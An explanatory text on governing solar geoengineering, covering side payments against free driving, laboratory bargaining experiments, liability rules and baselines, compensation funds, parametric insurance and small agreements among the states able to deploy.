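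When Bakalova and Belaia weighted countries by an index of power, the best level fell to 3.37. The potential free drivers then included India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. The United States, China, Japan, Russia, Canada and the United Kingdom all wanted less than the agreed level, so richer countries would mostly be paying poorer ones. Saudi Arabia would also qualify for payments, but Bakalova and Belaia suggest using tariffs or sanctions against rich free drivers instead. Their dollar amounts are only illustrative. Their model assumes that every country can deploy SAI, so it may overstate how many need paying.

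The range of acceptable payments widens when too much cooling is worse than too little. The payers then gain more from preventing free driving. The drivers also demand more money, because the agreed level of cooling is lower, but their demands rise more slowly than the payers' gains.

Cutting emissions narrows the range of total payments but makes an agreement cheaper. If cuts halved every bloc's ideal point, the lowest total payment would fall from 0.85 to about 0.21, and the highest from 4.41 to 1.10. Bakalova and Belaia treat emissions as fixed, but large payments might give a potential free driver less reason to cut its emissions.

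SAI might also impose a fixed harm on every country as soon as anyone starts it, however little they use. With squared losses, a moratorium is best for the five blocs as a group if this harm exceeds 0.36 per bloc, but E still prefers to deploy unless the harm exceeds 2.25. Between these values, the other blocs would have to pay E to respect the moratorium. The range of acceptable payments widens as the harm grows, because E gains less from deploying and the others lose more.

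Some agreements need no payments. If deployment is expensive, countries that want a lot of cooling may stay in the agreement to share the cost. If countries can reverse cooling, even only a little, that also removes the temptation to free drive.

The basic result depends on the generous assumptions that each country expects the others to keep cooperating if it leaves, and that everyone knows everyone else's ideal point. If E could misreport its ideal point as 2.0 °C, it would raise the agreed cooling to 0.7 °C and its own payment from 0.81 to 1.69. Bakalova and Belaia also acknowledge that a fund replaces free driving with free riding among the contributors. They show that contributors have no reason to give less once they have agreed on shares that exactly meet the target, but they don't show how contributors would agree on those shares.

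### Side payments in the laboratory

In *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (2023), Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues tested side payments with 264 students at the University of Bologna. Each team of two students received 150 tokens per round and chose how many units to produce, at 4 tokens each. The group's total set the level for everyone. Each team had an ideal level of 2, 6 or 10 units and lost 10 tokens for every unit the total was above or below it. The instructions never mentioned climate change.

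Teams played ten rounds in pairs, with payments available in the last five, and then fifteen rounds in groups of six. Each group of six had two teams with each ideal point, so the best total was 6, and free driving would raise the total to 10.

There were three versions of the game:

- **No payments.** Teams only chose how much to produce. These are the same data that Abatayo and colleagues used to demonstrate free driving.
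- **Free-form offers.** Any team could offer any other between 1 and 150 tokens to produce more than, less than or exactly a chosen amount.
- **Structured offers.** Only teams that wanted less than the highest ideal point in their group could make offers. They could request a total of 2 or 6 and offer 34 or 70 tokens. In groups of six, the two high teams had to share production equally to get paid, and they split the money equally.

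In both versions with payments, the computer transferred the money automatically if the recipient did what the offer required.

Lowering the total from 10 to 6 would cost each high team 40 tokens but save it 8 in production costs, so the two teams needed at least 64 tokens in compensation between them. Each of the other four teams would gain 40, so none could profitably pay 64 alone, but any two could together. Each had as much reason to hope that two others would pay as to join in paying.

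| | No payments | Free-form | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total, groups of six | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Rounds with any payment, groups of six | – | 68% | 28% |
| Rounds with payments from two or more teams, groups of six | – | 28% | 23% |
| Average total, pairs | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Rounds with a payment, pairs | – | 29% | 48% |
| Offers that would benefit both sides, pairs | – | 21% | 76% |
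| Such offers accepted, pairs | – | 43% | 81% |

Free-form offers lowered the average total only from 9.8 to 9.5, a drop that could easily be chance. Structured offers lowered it to 8.2, a statistically significant drop that still left it well above the optimum of 6. Groups without payments earned 586 tokens per round, compared with the 716 they would have earned at a total of 6. Earnings were about 3 per cent higher with free-form offers, which closed about 15 per cent of that gap, and about 8 per cent higher with structured offers, which closed about 36 per cent.

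### Why most offers failed

In groups of six, teams made at least one offer in 97 per cent of rounds with free-form offers and 87 per cent of rounds with structured ones. Payments were more common in the free-form groups, yet those groups did worse. Usually only one team paid, and its payment was too small to compensate both high teams. Even when teams made two or more offers to the high teams, all the offers went to the same high team 36 per cent of the time. The other could then produce more and undo the benefit.

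In pairs, most free-form offers to the team with the higher ideal point would have benefited the sender, but only 28 per cent would have benefited the recipient. For example, a team with an ideal point of 2 could gain 80 tokens if its partner cut production from 10 to 2. The partner needed at least 48 tokens to agree, so a sender that tried to keep most of the gain would get nothing. Recipients also rejected many good offers. Only about 9 per cent of free-form offers were accepted and benefited both teams, compared with about 61 per cent of structured ones.

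Confusion doesn't seem to explain these failures. Ghidoni and colleagues had two assistants classify the private chat messages that teams sent while deciding on offers. Only 7 per cent of messages in the free-form version and 3 per cent in the structured version showed confusion. About a third of the free-form messages and 30 per cent of the structured ones were about offers being useless. Teams with the most at stake weren't more likely to make good offers. In an extra free-form session, pairs kept playing for fifteen more rounds, and payments still failed to stop free driving.

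The structured version combined two changes, a narrower menu and rules that made the high teams act as a bloc. To compare their effects, Ghidoni and colleagues looked at the pairs, where no team had a partner to form a bloc with. The structured version still did significantly better than the free-form one. If the bloc rules had added much, this advantage should have been larger in groups of six, but it was not measurably larger. The narrower menu therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, although with only six free-form groups and ten structured ones, the study could have missed a modest benefit from blocs.

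The menu may have worked because it spared the teams the hardest part of the negotiation, which was finding a price that could benefit both sides. Ghidoni and colleagues could choose such prices because they knew every team's ideal point. An offer of 34 tokens worked between teams whose ideal points were 4 units apart, and an offer of 70 worked when they were 8 apart. Diplomats drawing up a similar menu for SAI would first have to estimate how much each country would lose by holding back, and the free driver would want a high estimate of its own loss.

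### What might change outside the laboratory

Governments could do better than the students because they can talk to one another, while teams in the experiment could send offers but not messages. Ghidoni and colleagues note that most experiments on Coasean bargaining allow free discussion and usually find efficient results, while experiments without it often don't. Months of diplomacy could help the payers agree on their shares and keep them from all paying the same recipient. Governments would also have more at stake than the students, who earned an average of 21 euros.

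Other differences would make agreement harder for governments. The teams knew everyone's ideal point, saw every offer and dealt with at most five other teams, whereas governments have private information, can make secret offers and would take part in far greater numbers. A high-ideal country might also come to see its preferred level of cooling as a right and demand more than its actual loss to give it up. Ghidoni and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

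The experiment also made compliance automatic. A real agreement could hold the money in escrow and release it each year after inspectors confirmed that E had stayed within the limit. E could hardly cheat in secret, but the payers might be less reliable, since their parliaments would have to approve the money every year for decades. If E scrapped its aircraft, it would lose its bargaining position and might soon receive less. E would therefore have a reason to keep the fleet ready, leaving the others exposed to deployment if the deal broke down.

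### Paying for threats

A common objection to side payments is that they reward threats. If E would really deploy without the money, paying it at least benefits everyone else. But if B, whose ideal point is 0.2 °C, claims to want 1.5 °C and demands 0.325 to stay at 0.2 °C, it would be taking money for doing what it already wanted. Carrying out the threat would leave B 0.975 worse off, so the demand works only if A doesn't know B's true ideal point.

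B could make the claim more convincing by building aircraft. If the payments exceeded the cost of a fleet, other countries would have reason to build one too. Some might build fleets to bargain for payments, then use them after a drought or a change of government. A payment scheme could therefore increase the number of countries able to act alone.

Something similar happened in a UN carbon market. Factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22 earned credits for destroying a by-product, HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories appear to have produced extra HFC-23 to be paid for destroying it. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

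Basing payments on measured heat or crop losses, instead of a government's claims, would make bluffing harder. It could also give a country less reason to protect itself, if better irrigation or cooler housing reduced its payment. Refusing to pay for fleets built after a certain date would discourage new claimants, but the payers might struggle to keep that rule when a new free driver was ready to deploy.

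The payers could also spend the money on protecting E from heat, so that it wanted less cooling. Bakalova and Belaia describe their fund as a kind of adaptation fund, although their model only requires the money to make restraint worthwhile. If irrigation, flood defences and cooler buildings reduced E's ideal point from 1.5 to 1.0 °C, E would choose to stop at 1.0 °C. The other four blocs' combined loss would fall by 1.5, and they wouldn't have to rely on a promise from E. Such help would also be less attractive than cash to a government that was only pretending to need cooling. But these projects take years to build, and a government already facing deadly heat may not wait for them.

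## Liability and compensation for harmed regions

Side payments require the countries that SAI would harm to pay the country that wants to deploy it. Liability instead gives the deployer a legal duty to pay for the harm it causes. This could compensate harmed countries and make the deployer take their losses into account. Harmed countries could receive the money through a legal claim, a fund or an insurance policy, which differ mainly in how much the victim has to prove.

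### How liability changes the deployer's choice

Suppose E decides how much to deploy and must pay every other bloc for any cooling beyond that bloc's ideal point. E gains 0.25 from each degree of cooling but owes 0.75 per degree to A, which wants none. Above 0.2 °C, it would owe B another 0.75 per degree. E therefore deploys nothing. The total loss is 0.750, compared with 3.375 under free driving and 0.70 at the best level of cooling, 0.2 °C.

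E stops too early because it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. B, C and D would each gain 0.25 per degree from the first 0.2 °C, but E has no reason to count those gains. Pfrommer (2018), in *A Model of Solar Radiation Management Liability*, found the same problem when he applied liability to Weitzman's free driver. Under strict liability, a deployer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. If harm means any cooling beyond a country's ideal point, strict liability generally leads to too little SAI.

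If B, C, D and E deploy together and compensate A, they gain 1.00 per degree between them up to 0.2 °C and owe A 0.75 per degree. Beyond that, C, D and E gain 0.75 per degree, while A and B lose 1.50. The group therefore stops at 0.2 °C and pays A 0.15, which leaves A as well off as it would be without SAI. Weitzman's voting rule produces the same level of cooling but does not compensate A. Pfrommer suggests that such coalitions could correct the bias in strict liability, but he did not model them.

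The group's four members gain 0.20 from the cooling and pay A 0.15, so they have only 0.05 to share. Any three of them would gain exactly what they owed A and would have no reason to go ahead, so each of the four could demand most of the 0.05. A would also be tempted to exaggerate its loss. If it claimed to lose 0.95 per degree, the group would still deploy, and A would receive 0.19 for a loss of 0.15.

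Liability also gives E little reason to take part. If E alone is liable, it deploys nothing and loses 0.375, as much as under a ban. If it joins the other three and pays a quarter of A's compensation, it loses 0.3625. It loses nothing if it deploys as much as it likes and refuses to pay. Liability therefore needs the same outside pressure as a voting rule.

### Which climate to compare with

To measure harm, a court or treaty has to choose a baseline, meaning the climate that a country would otherwise have had or was entitled to. Suppose a country would lose 100 from global warming without SAI and loses 40 with it. If the baseline is the climate without SAI, the country has gained 60 and the deployer owes it nothing. If the baseline is the climate before warming, the country has lost 40 and the deployer owes it that amount. If SAI instead raised the country's loss to 120, the deployer would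 owe 20 under the no-SAI baseline and 120 under the pre-warming baseline. Under the pre-warming baseline, the deployer therefore pays for damage that greenhouse gases caused.

The choice matters most when every country wants some cooling. In the warmer version of the example, each bloc's ideal point is 1 °C higher, ranging from 1.0 °C for A to 2.5 °C for E. The best level is 1.2 °C, with a total loss of 0.70. The table shows what E would do if it alone were liable and owed nothing unless it deployed.

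| What E must pay for | Cooling E chooses (°C) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 3.375 |
| Harm compared with a climate without SAI | 1.33 | 0.800 |
| Cooling beyond each bloc's ideal point | 1.0 | 0.750 |
| All losses compared with the climate before warming | 0 | 2.000 |

Under the first of these baselines, A can't claim compensation until cooling passes 1.33 °C, because up to that point it is no worse off than it would be without SAI. Pfrommer shows that this baseline ignores some harm, since each extra bit of cooling above 1.0 °C already hurts A. Measuring harm from the ideal point corrects that, but E then stops cooling slightly too soon. Either rule works well here, and E never pays anyone because the prospect of paying is enough to deter it.

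The last row assumes that each bloc's ideal point is the amount of cooling that would restore its pre-warming climate. At the best level of 1.2 °C, E would lose 0.325 itself and owe the others 0.375, a total of 0.70. It would lose only 0.625 by doing nothing, so it does nothing, even though every bloc wants at least 1 °C of cooling. A baseline that looks generous to victims can leave them worse off by discouraging a programme that would have helped them.

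Some countries may also claim compensation for losing the benefits of warming. *Liability for Solar Geoengineering* (Horton, Parker and Keith, 2015) gives the examples of Arctic oil and gas, new shipping routes and better harvests in the far north. In the original example, A could be such a country, since any cooling harms it. If a treaty excluded such claims, E alone would deploy 0.2 °C, because the compensation it owed B for any further cooling would exceed its own gain. That is the best level overall, but A would bear its loss of 0.15 without compensation. Governments would have to decide whether a country has any right to a warmer climate.

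### Strict liability or a standard of reasonable conduct

A treaty could instead make the deployer pay only if it was negligent, meaning it cooled beyond a reasonable level. If judges set that level at 0.2 °C, E would cool by exactly 0.2 °C and owe nothing, so A would receive no compensation. Pfrommer proves that such a rule can reach the best level in general if judges measure harm from each country's ideal point and weigh everyone's gains and losses. But he thinks international courts are unlikely to apply it, because they generally can't consider benefits to countries that aren't parties to the case.

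Separate lawsuits can produce the opposite mistake by allowing too much cooling. Suppose E gains 1.2 per degree instead of 0.25, which makes 0.5 °C the best level. A judge who heard only A's claim would compare E's gain of 1.2 with A's loss of 0.75 and find E's conduct reasonable up to 1.5 °C, far above the best level. Judges hearing B, C and D separately would agree. In a joint case, the judge would see that A and B together lose 1.5 for each degree above 0.2 °C and would set the limit there, somewhat below the best level.

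To compare liability rules on a larger scale, Pfrommer used results from 13 climate models for 22 regions. The models simulated dimming the sun, not adding aerosols, to offset warming from carbon dioxide. He assumed that every region wants its preindustrial climate and that losses grow with the square of the distance from it. In the table, a level of 1 returns average global temperature to its preindustrial value, and damage is a percentage of what warming would cause without geoengineering.

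| Rule | Level, judged by temperature | Damage left | Level, judged by rainfall | Damage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for all regions together | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 5.1% |
| Free driving | 1.12 | 1.8% | 2.93 | 658% |
| Strict liability, counting from each region's ideal | 0.96 | 0.3% | 0.74 | 5.8% |
| Strict liability, compared with no geoengineering | 1.12 | 1.8% | 1.03 | 12.1% |

Free driving does little damage when measured by temperature, because the regions want almost the same amount of cooling. The damage is severe when measured by rainfall, but either form of liability prevents nearly all of the extra damage. The deployer still does some cooling, unlike E, which gives up entirely, because squared losses make the first steps of cooling very valuable to the region that most wants them. These results assume that courts can measure the harm exactly, that the deployer pays, and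 that every region prefers its preindustrial climate.

### Proving that SAI caused the harm

Courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's act. Nobody can answer that for a single drought, because droughts also happen without SAI. Scientists can estimate how much SAI changed the odds through event attribution, which compares how often such a drought occurs in climate models run with and without SAI. If the drought's yearly probability is p₀ without SAI and p₁ with it, the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p₀/p₁.

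Suppose a drought costs a country 100 and would strike once every 20 years without SAI. Courts in many countries require a claim to be more likely than not. Here, that means SAI must have more than doubled the risk of drought, so that more than 50 per cent of the risk is attributable to it. The table compares that rule with one that awards the attributable fraction of every drought's cost.

| Chance of drought with SAI | Fraction of attributable risk | Extra expected loss a year | Expected payment under the 50 per cent rule | Expected payment in proportion |
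|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 40% | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 in 8 | 60% | 7.50 | 12.50 | 7.50 |

Under the 50 per cent rule, the deployer pays nothing if it raises the risk of drought moderately, but if it raises the risk a lot, it pays for every drought, including those that would have happened anyway. Proportional payments match the extra harm in both cases, so they give the deployer a better incentive. Horton and colleagues found some legal support for each approach. English judges have accepted that something can count as the cause if it more than doubles a risk. A Japanese court awarded damages in proportion to probability in a case about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning.

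Researchers have applied event attribution to many disasters, including the European heatwave of 2003, the British floods of 2000 and the East African drought of 2011. SAI would add a difficulty because nobody could observe the climate without it once deployment began. Claims would therefore depend on models, which disagree most about regional rainfall. Each side could probably find scientists to support its case. Horton and colleagues also warn that countries might make claims nobody could disprove.

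Larger programmes would be easier to hold liable, because their effects would stand out more clearly from ordinary weather. Gradual deployment might do less harm but leave its victims unable to prove what caused it. This creates a conflict for a liability treaty, which is supposed to encourage caution.

A country could also suffer from one effect of SAI while benefiting overall. For example, SAI might cause a drought that destroys a harvest but prevent two severe floods in the same decade. The deployer would want credit for preventing the floods, but Horton and colleagues know of no precedent for excusing harm because the defendant was preventing some other harm. A treaty that ignored the benefits would overcharge the deployer, but counting them would require modeling all the disasters that SAI prevented.

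### What international law already requires

States already have a duty to prevent significant harm to one another's territory. In the Trail Smelter case, a tribunal ruled in 1941 that Canada was responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. But the duty requires only due diligence, or reasonable care. A deployer that assessed the risks, consulted other countries and monitored the results might have met its duty even if the monsoon failed.

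Horton and colleagues therefore distinguish state responsibility, which arises when a state breaks an international obligation, from state liability, which can cover harm from lawful acts. State responsibility is the weaker protection for victims of SAI because they would have to prove a breach as well as the cause of their losses. In 2015 Reichwein, Hubert and colleagues found serious obstacles to using it to protect victims, especially in proving causation. State liability would not require victims to prove a breach, but governments usually have to create it by treaty. Pfrommer cites Saxler, Siegfried and Proelss for the view that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, may already provide some basis for it.

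The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change, given on 23 July 2025, strengthens the case for state responsibility. The judges concluded that customary law requires states to use stringent due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state that breaches this duty may have to make full reparation, including compensation, if the causal link between the breach and the injury is sufficiently direct and certain. The judges thought this test was flexible enough for climate change but said claimants would have to meet it in each case.

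The UN General Assembly had asked the court about greenhouse gas emissions, so the opinion doesn't settle how these rules apply to SAI. If a single country deployed SAI, a claimant would mostly avoid one of the hardest problems in an emissions case, dividing the blame among nearly 200 countries, but would still have to show that SAI caused the damage. Opponents could argue that SAI violates the duty to protect the climate, while a hot country could argue that SAI was its only remaining way to fulfil that duty. The opinion isn't binding, and the court can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

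### The one state liability claim

Most liability treaties cover commercial activities and allow victims to sue companies in national courts. Governments are generally immune from such suits, and Horton and colleagues expect governments to run any SAI programme. The closest precedent is therefore the 1972 Space Liability Convention, the only treaty based entirely on the liability of states. A state that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage it does on the ground, with no upper limit, even if the state was not at fault. If several states launched it together, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them.

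By 2015, states had used the convention only once. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up. It claimed about 6 million, leaving out costs the Soviet Union had signalled it would not cover, and accepted 3 million in 1981.

Horton and colleagues take the settlement as a sign that claims between states can work, even between Cold War rivals. But nobody doubted whose satellite it was, and Canada still recovered less than a quarter of its costs. If the two sides had failed to agree, a three-member commission could have made an award, but the award would have been binding only if both had agreed to that in advance. A victim of SAI would find it much harder to prove causation and might claim thousands of times more money.

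The amount of compensation that might be owed is very uncertain. Horton and colleagues assumed that SAI might cost the worst-affected countries about 1 per cent of their GDP, the same share that an early estimate suggested for climate change itself. In 2015 that was about $10 billion for an economy the size of Indonesia's and $100 billion for one the size of China's. These figures show only the possible scale, because they are not based on any study of SAI damage.

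Governments have also been slow to accept new liability treaties. Horton and colleagues listed five agreements adopted between 1993 and 2010, on subjects such as hazardous waste and accidents in Antarctica, that had not yet taken effect. One of them, on genetically modified organisms, took effect in 2018. Climate negotiators have been especially wary. They left liability out of the 2015 Paris Agreement (*Solar geoengineering, governance, and parametric insurance*, Climate Policy, 2019).

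### Paying through a fund

A fund could avoid some of these problems by collecting money before anyone suffers harm. The best-known example covers oil spills. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Britain. It had a Bermudan owner, a Liberian registration and charterers from two other countries, so it was hard to work out who should pay. Two years later, governments adopted a convention that made tanker owners strictly liable up to a limit and required them to carry insurance. A second convention, in 1971, created a fund for losses above that limit, financed by companies that import oil.

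The first limits were too low, and governments raised them after further spills. Under agreements made in 1992, the victims of one accident could together receive up to 135 million special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account. For countries that joined an additional fund created in 2003, the limit rose to 750 million, or about $1.3 billion in 2014 dollars. By 2013 the funds had paid out £569 million for 147 incidents, and claimants had settled the vast majority of cases out of court. Large spills also became much rarer, and the prospect of having to pay may have contributed.

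Much of this success depended on conditions that SAI lacks. The source of an oil spill is usually obvious, shipowners need access to foreign ports, and national courts can order companies to pay. A bad monsoon could also cost several countries far more than the whole fund could provide, and another could follow the next year. An SAI fund could still copy the advance contributions and the neutral staff who decide claims. Horton and colleagues argue that this would make payments less political, since victims would not have to confront a foreign government directly.

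Sharing the cost of compensation more widely also changes what the deployer does. Suppose a fund compensates every bloc that gets more cooling than it wants, and E sets the level of cooling but pays only part of the cost.

| E's share of the compensation | Cooling E chooses (°C) |
|---|---|
| More than 1/3 | 0 |
| Between 1/6 and 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Between 1/9 and 1/6 | 0.5 |
| Between 1/12 and 1/9 | 0.8 |
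| Less than 1/12 | 1.5 |

If E pays a quarter of the compensation, it chooses the best level without a joint decision by the four blocs, because its reduced share happens to offset the benefits to others that it would otherwise ignore. If it pays only a twentieth, it returns to free driving and leaves the other contributors to pay for most of the harm. A fund with many contributors could therefore protect victims but also encourage deployment. Governments could prevent this by making each country's contribution rise with the amount of SAI it carries out.

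### Deciding who pays after the damage

Governments might agree to compensate victims but decide later how to split the bill. Baranski and Kim (2023), in *Sharing the Burden of Endogenous Negative Externalities*, tested a similar arrangement with 192 students at Seoul National University. In groups of three, each student could claim up to 200 tokens from a common account. Each token claimed cost the group 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 tokens, depending on the version of the game. The computer then picked one member's plan for dividing the total cost, and the group voted on it, by majority rule in some groups and by unanimity in others. If the vote failed, each member paid half of the total cost, so the group paid one and a half times as much.

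In theory, unanimity can't discourage anyone from claiming. Nobody has to accept more than half of the cost, and a selfish proposer would pay nothing and charge the other two members half each. A member would therefore expect to pay a third of the cost of each token they claimed and keep the whole token. A majority could discourage claims by making the largest claimant pay for everything. If each token cost the group 1.6, a member who claimed more than the others would pay that full amount whenever someone else proposed the plan, which would be two-thirds of the time. The expected cost would be about 1.07 per token, which is more than the token would be worth to the member.

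The students didn't achieve this. The table shows how much they claimed as a share of the maximum.

| Cost to the group per token | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 97% |
| 1.2 | 84% | 81% |
| 1.6 | 73% | 74% |

Claims fell as the cost rose, but they did not differ significantly between voting rules. Under majority rule, half of the proposals put nearly the whole cost on one person, usually the largest claimant. But large claimants often charged someone else when it was their turn to propose, so large claims were punished too unreliably to change behaviour. Under unanimity, most proposals divided the cost among all three members, and groups failed to agree more often. Disagreement also became more common as the cost rose.

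Every player in this game helped cause the damage and faced part of the bill, so the results are better evidence of how deployers would divide a debt among themselves than of whether they would compensate an outsider such as A. The students also couldn't discuss their plans before voting. Even so, a promise to settle the shares later probably wouldn't restrain a deployer, particularly if it expected to influence the settlement. An agreement that fixed the shares before deployment would give each country a clearer idea of what extra cooling would cost it.

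### Insurance that pays without proof

Parametric insurance pays when a measured index, such as rainfall, crosses a set value. The policyholder doesn't have to prove what caused the bad weather or how much it lost. *Multilateral parametric climate risk insurance* (Horton and Keith, 2019) proposes that countries wanting to deploy SAI should offer this insurance at a reduced price to any country that wants it. In return, buyers would promise not to obstruct deployment.

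Suppose a policy pays 100 whenever rain in the growing season falls below 300 mm. Climate models predict that without SAI this will happen once every ten years, so a fair premium is 10 a year. The deployers believe that SAI would halve the risk, and they offer the policy for 5 a year. An opponent fears that SAI would double the risk to one year in five.

| What SAI does to the risk of drought | Average yearly payout | Buyer's premium | Cost to the deployers |
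|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it, as the deployers expect | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Doubles it, as the opponent fears | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The premiums go into an internationally managed fund, and the deployers make up any shortfall. If SAI reduces risk as much as the deployers predict, the insurance costs them nothing and the buyer gets cheaper cover against a smaller risk, but if the opponent is right that the risk is greater, the deployers pay the difference. The offer is therefore most attractive to governments that distrust the deployers' models, and it gives the deployers a reason not to exaggerate how well SAI works. Horton and Keith suggest that policies might last at least a decade, so the deployers couldn't raise the price after the first drought.

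A buyer would also need a promise about how much SAI the deployers would carry out. Otherwise it could drop its objections to 0.2 °C of cooling and later face 1.5 °C. The prospect of higher payouts would discourage the deployers from going further, but only if the policy covered the kinds of damage that resulted. The contract could require new consent for any increase, although this would be difficult to enforce against a powerful deployer.

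Insurance doesn't remove the incentive to bluff. Horton and Keith admit that a country that favoured SAI might pretend to oppose it to get cheap insurance. They suggest limiting a country's say over deployment in proportion to the amount of reduced-rate cover it buys, but acknowledge that this could be unfair. Poor countries would probably need the most insurance, so they could lose the most influence.

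The deployers would also take on a risk they didn't create. To avoid disputes about causation, the fund pays for every drought below the set value, including those due to greenhouse gases or chance. If emissions rose faster than expected, the deployers could face large bills even though SAI had worked as promised. The parties could adjust premiums as emissions changed, but each adjustment would reopen the dispute about causation.

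### What regional insurance pools can and can't cover

Governments already buy parametric insurance through pools in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific. Horton and Keith reported in 2019 that 59 states belonged to them. These pools show that governments will accept automatic payments based on an index, but the pools are small. The Caribbean pool paid out $61.4 million in 2017, while Horton and colleagues' rough estimate for one country the size of Indonesia was $10 billion. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, the Caribbean pool's payments to Jamaica came to about 1 per cent of the estimated damage. Such payments help a government through the first weeks of a disaster and aren't meant to cover the whole loss.

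An SAI pool would also struggle to spread its risks. Hurricanes rarely hit every Caribbean island in the same season, so premiums from some members can pay for damage to others. But if SAI weakened the South Asian monsoon, several very large countries could claim at once, perhaps for years. Private insurers might refuse to cover this or charge too much. The guarantee would then depend on the deployers' treasuries, and other countries would have to trust the deployers to keep paying during a costly failure.

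Even a well-funded pool has basis risk, the chance that the index doesn't match the actual damage. In the example, a season with 310 mm of rain would be just above the limit and would trigger no payment, even if most of the rain fell after the crops had died. Malawi had a similar problem with its insurance from the African pool in 2016, when a severe drought left millions of people short of food. The pool's model at first showed that no payment was due because it assumed a slower-growing kind of maize than many farmers had planted. Malawi received about $8 million only after a review, months later.

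SAI could worsen this problem by changing the climate in ways that old records don't reflect. Countries could insure against more things, such as the timing of rain or soil temperature, but each addition would make the policy more expensive and harder to agree on. They could also combine automatic insurance with a smaller fund for losses that the index missed. Claimants would have to show their losses, though not necessarily that SAI caused them.

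### Objections to compensation

Some critics doubt that any compensation scheme could be fair. In 2011, the philosopher Martin Bunzl raised doubts about compensating for geoengineering harms. In 2014, Toby Svoboda and Peter Irvine argued that such schemes face two kinds of uncertainty. Scientists may be unable to detect particular harms and trace them to SAI, and people disagree about who should pay, who should receive money and how much. The deployer could pay because it caused the harm, but so could the countries that gained most from SAI, those that could best afford it, or those whose emissions created the need for it.

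Pak-Hang Wong, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu replied that these difficulties aren't special to geoengineering, because climate change already raises most of them. They suggested considering compensation for both together, without requiring victims to prove fault. Parametric insurance partly does this, since it pays out for a drought whether greenhouse gases, SAI or chance caused it. This avoids the scientific question of what caused the drought, but negotiators would still have to decide who bears the cost when they set the premiums and payouts.

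Experience with climate change also gives little reason to expect generous payments. Governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage from climate change, but by late 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion to it. Countries that deployed SAI might contribute more if they needed others' consent, but they might lose interest in paying once the programme was running and stopping it had become dangerous.

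Horton and Keith accept that money can't make up for some of the losses SAI might cause, and that insurance wouldn't satisfy people who object to deliberately changing the climate or who fear that SAI will weaken efforts to cut emissions. These people may see an offer of payment as an attempt to buy their consent. A scheme designed around droughts and floods would therefore address only some of the objections governments have raised.

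Compensation also depends on whether anyone with power insists on it. Horton and Keith assume that a deployer would want to win over its opponents because they could retaliate through trade or diplomacy. But the countries most likely to need compensation often have little power to retaliate. Horton, Lefale and Keith (2021) revised the proposal in *Parametric Insurance for Solar Geoengineering* after studying the Pacific insurance scheme. They made the main negotiation one among rich countries, rather than between rich and poor ones, because they thought this better reflected the distribution of power. This version assumes that rich countries broadly support climate insurance for poorer ones. If they don't, a vulnerable country with a strong claim to compensation might find no powerful country willing to press it.

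## Agreements among the states able to deploy

An agreement can restrain SAI only if it includes the states able to deploy it. Some scholars would therefore start with a minilateral agreement, made among those few states rather than all the states affected. It has fewer parties to satisfy than a UN treaty, and every party is a government whose restraint matters.

One precedent is the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated and then opened to all other countries. More than a hundred countries signed, but nearly all the reduction in fallout came from the three that had been testing. France and China, the other two nuclear powers of the 1960s, refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The three founders also gave up less than it seems because they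 could still test underground, whereas a free driver that stops using SAI has no such substitute.

### What each new member changes

Suppose the members of an agreement choose the level of cooling that minimises their combined loss, ignoring everyone outside, and make side payments to one another. The table adds members to the five-bloc example one or two at a time, starting with the bloc that wants the most cooling.

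| Members | Cooling (°C) | Members' loss | Outsiders' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.5 | 0 | 3.375 | 3.375 |
| D and E | 0.8 | 0.175 | 1.275 | 1.450 |
| C, D and E | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.925 |
| All five | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |

D and E stop at 0.8 °C because D would lose 0.75 from each further degree and E would gain only 0.25. D would lose 0.525 if E acted alone, and E loses 0.175 by stopping at D's level, so any payment from D to E between those two figures leaves both better off. When C joins, the level falls to 0.5 °C by the same calculation.

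The first partner makes the largest difference. The agreement between D and E removes 72 per cent of the avoidable loss, and adding C raises this to 92 per cent. If B joined but A stayed out, the four members as a group would be indifferent between 0.2 and 0.5 °C, because B would lose from extra cooling exactly what the other three gained.

But free driving is a low standard for judging the agreement among C, D and E, which leaves the world slightly worse off than if nobody had used SAI. With no deployment, the total loss would be 0.750. Compared with that outcome, the agreement's members gain 0.375, while A loses 0.375 and B loses 0.175. A small agreement can therefore restrain its most extreme member and still let its members benefit from deployment that harms other countries.

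### Starting small and growing

Ian Lloyd and Michael Oppenheimer proposed a design of this kind in 2014. It would start with a few countries and allow more to join later, so that governments could reach a first agreement without waiting for the whole world.

The order in which countries join could matter more than how many do. Suppose only D and E can deploy, and they have agreed on 0.8 °C of cooling. If they admit B alone, the best level for the three members is 0.2 °C, which is also best for the world. D and E each lose another 0.15 from the change, but B saves 0.45, so it can compensate them both and still gain. If they admit C instead, cooling falls only to 0.5 °C, and if they admit A, it falls to zero. Admitting one well-chosen outsider can therefore do as much good as admitting all three, although A would save 0.45 from the agreement with B without contributing to the compensation.

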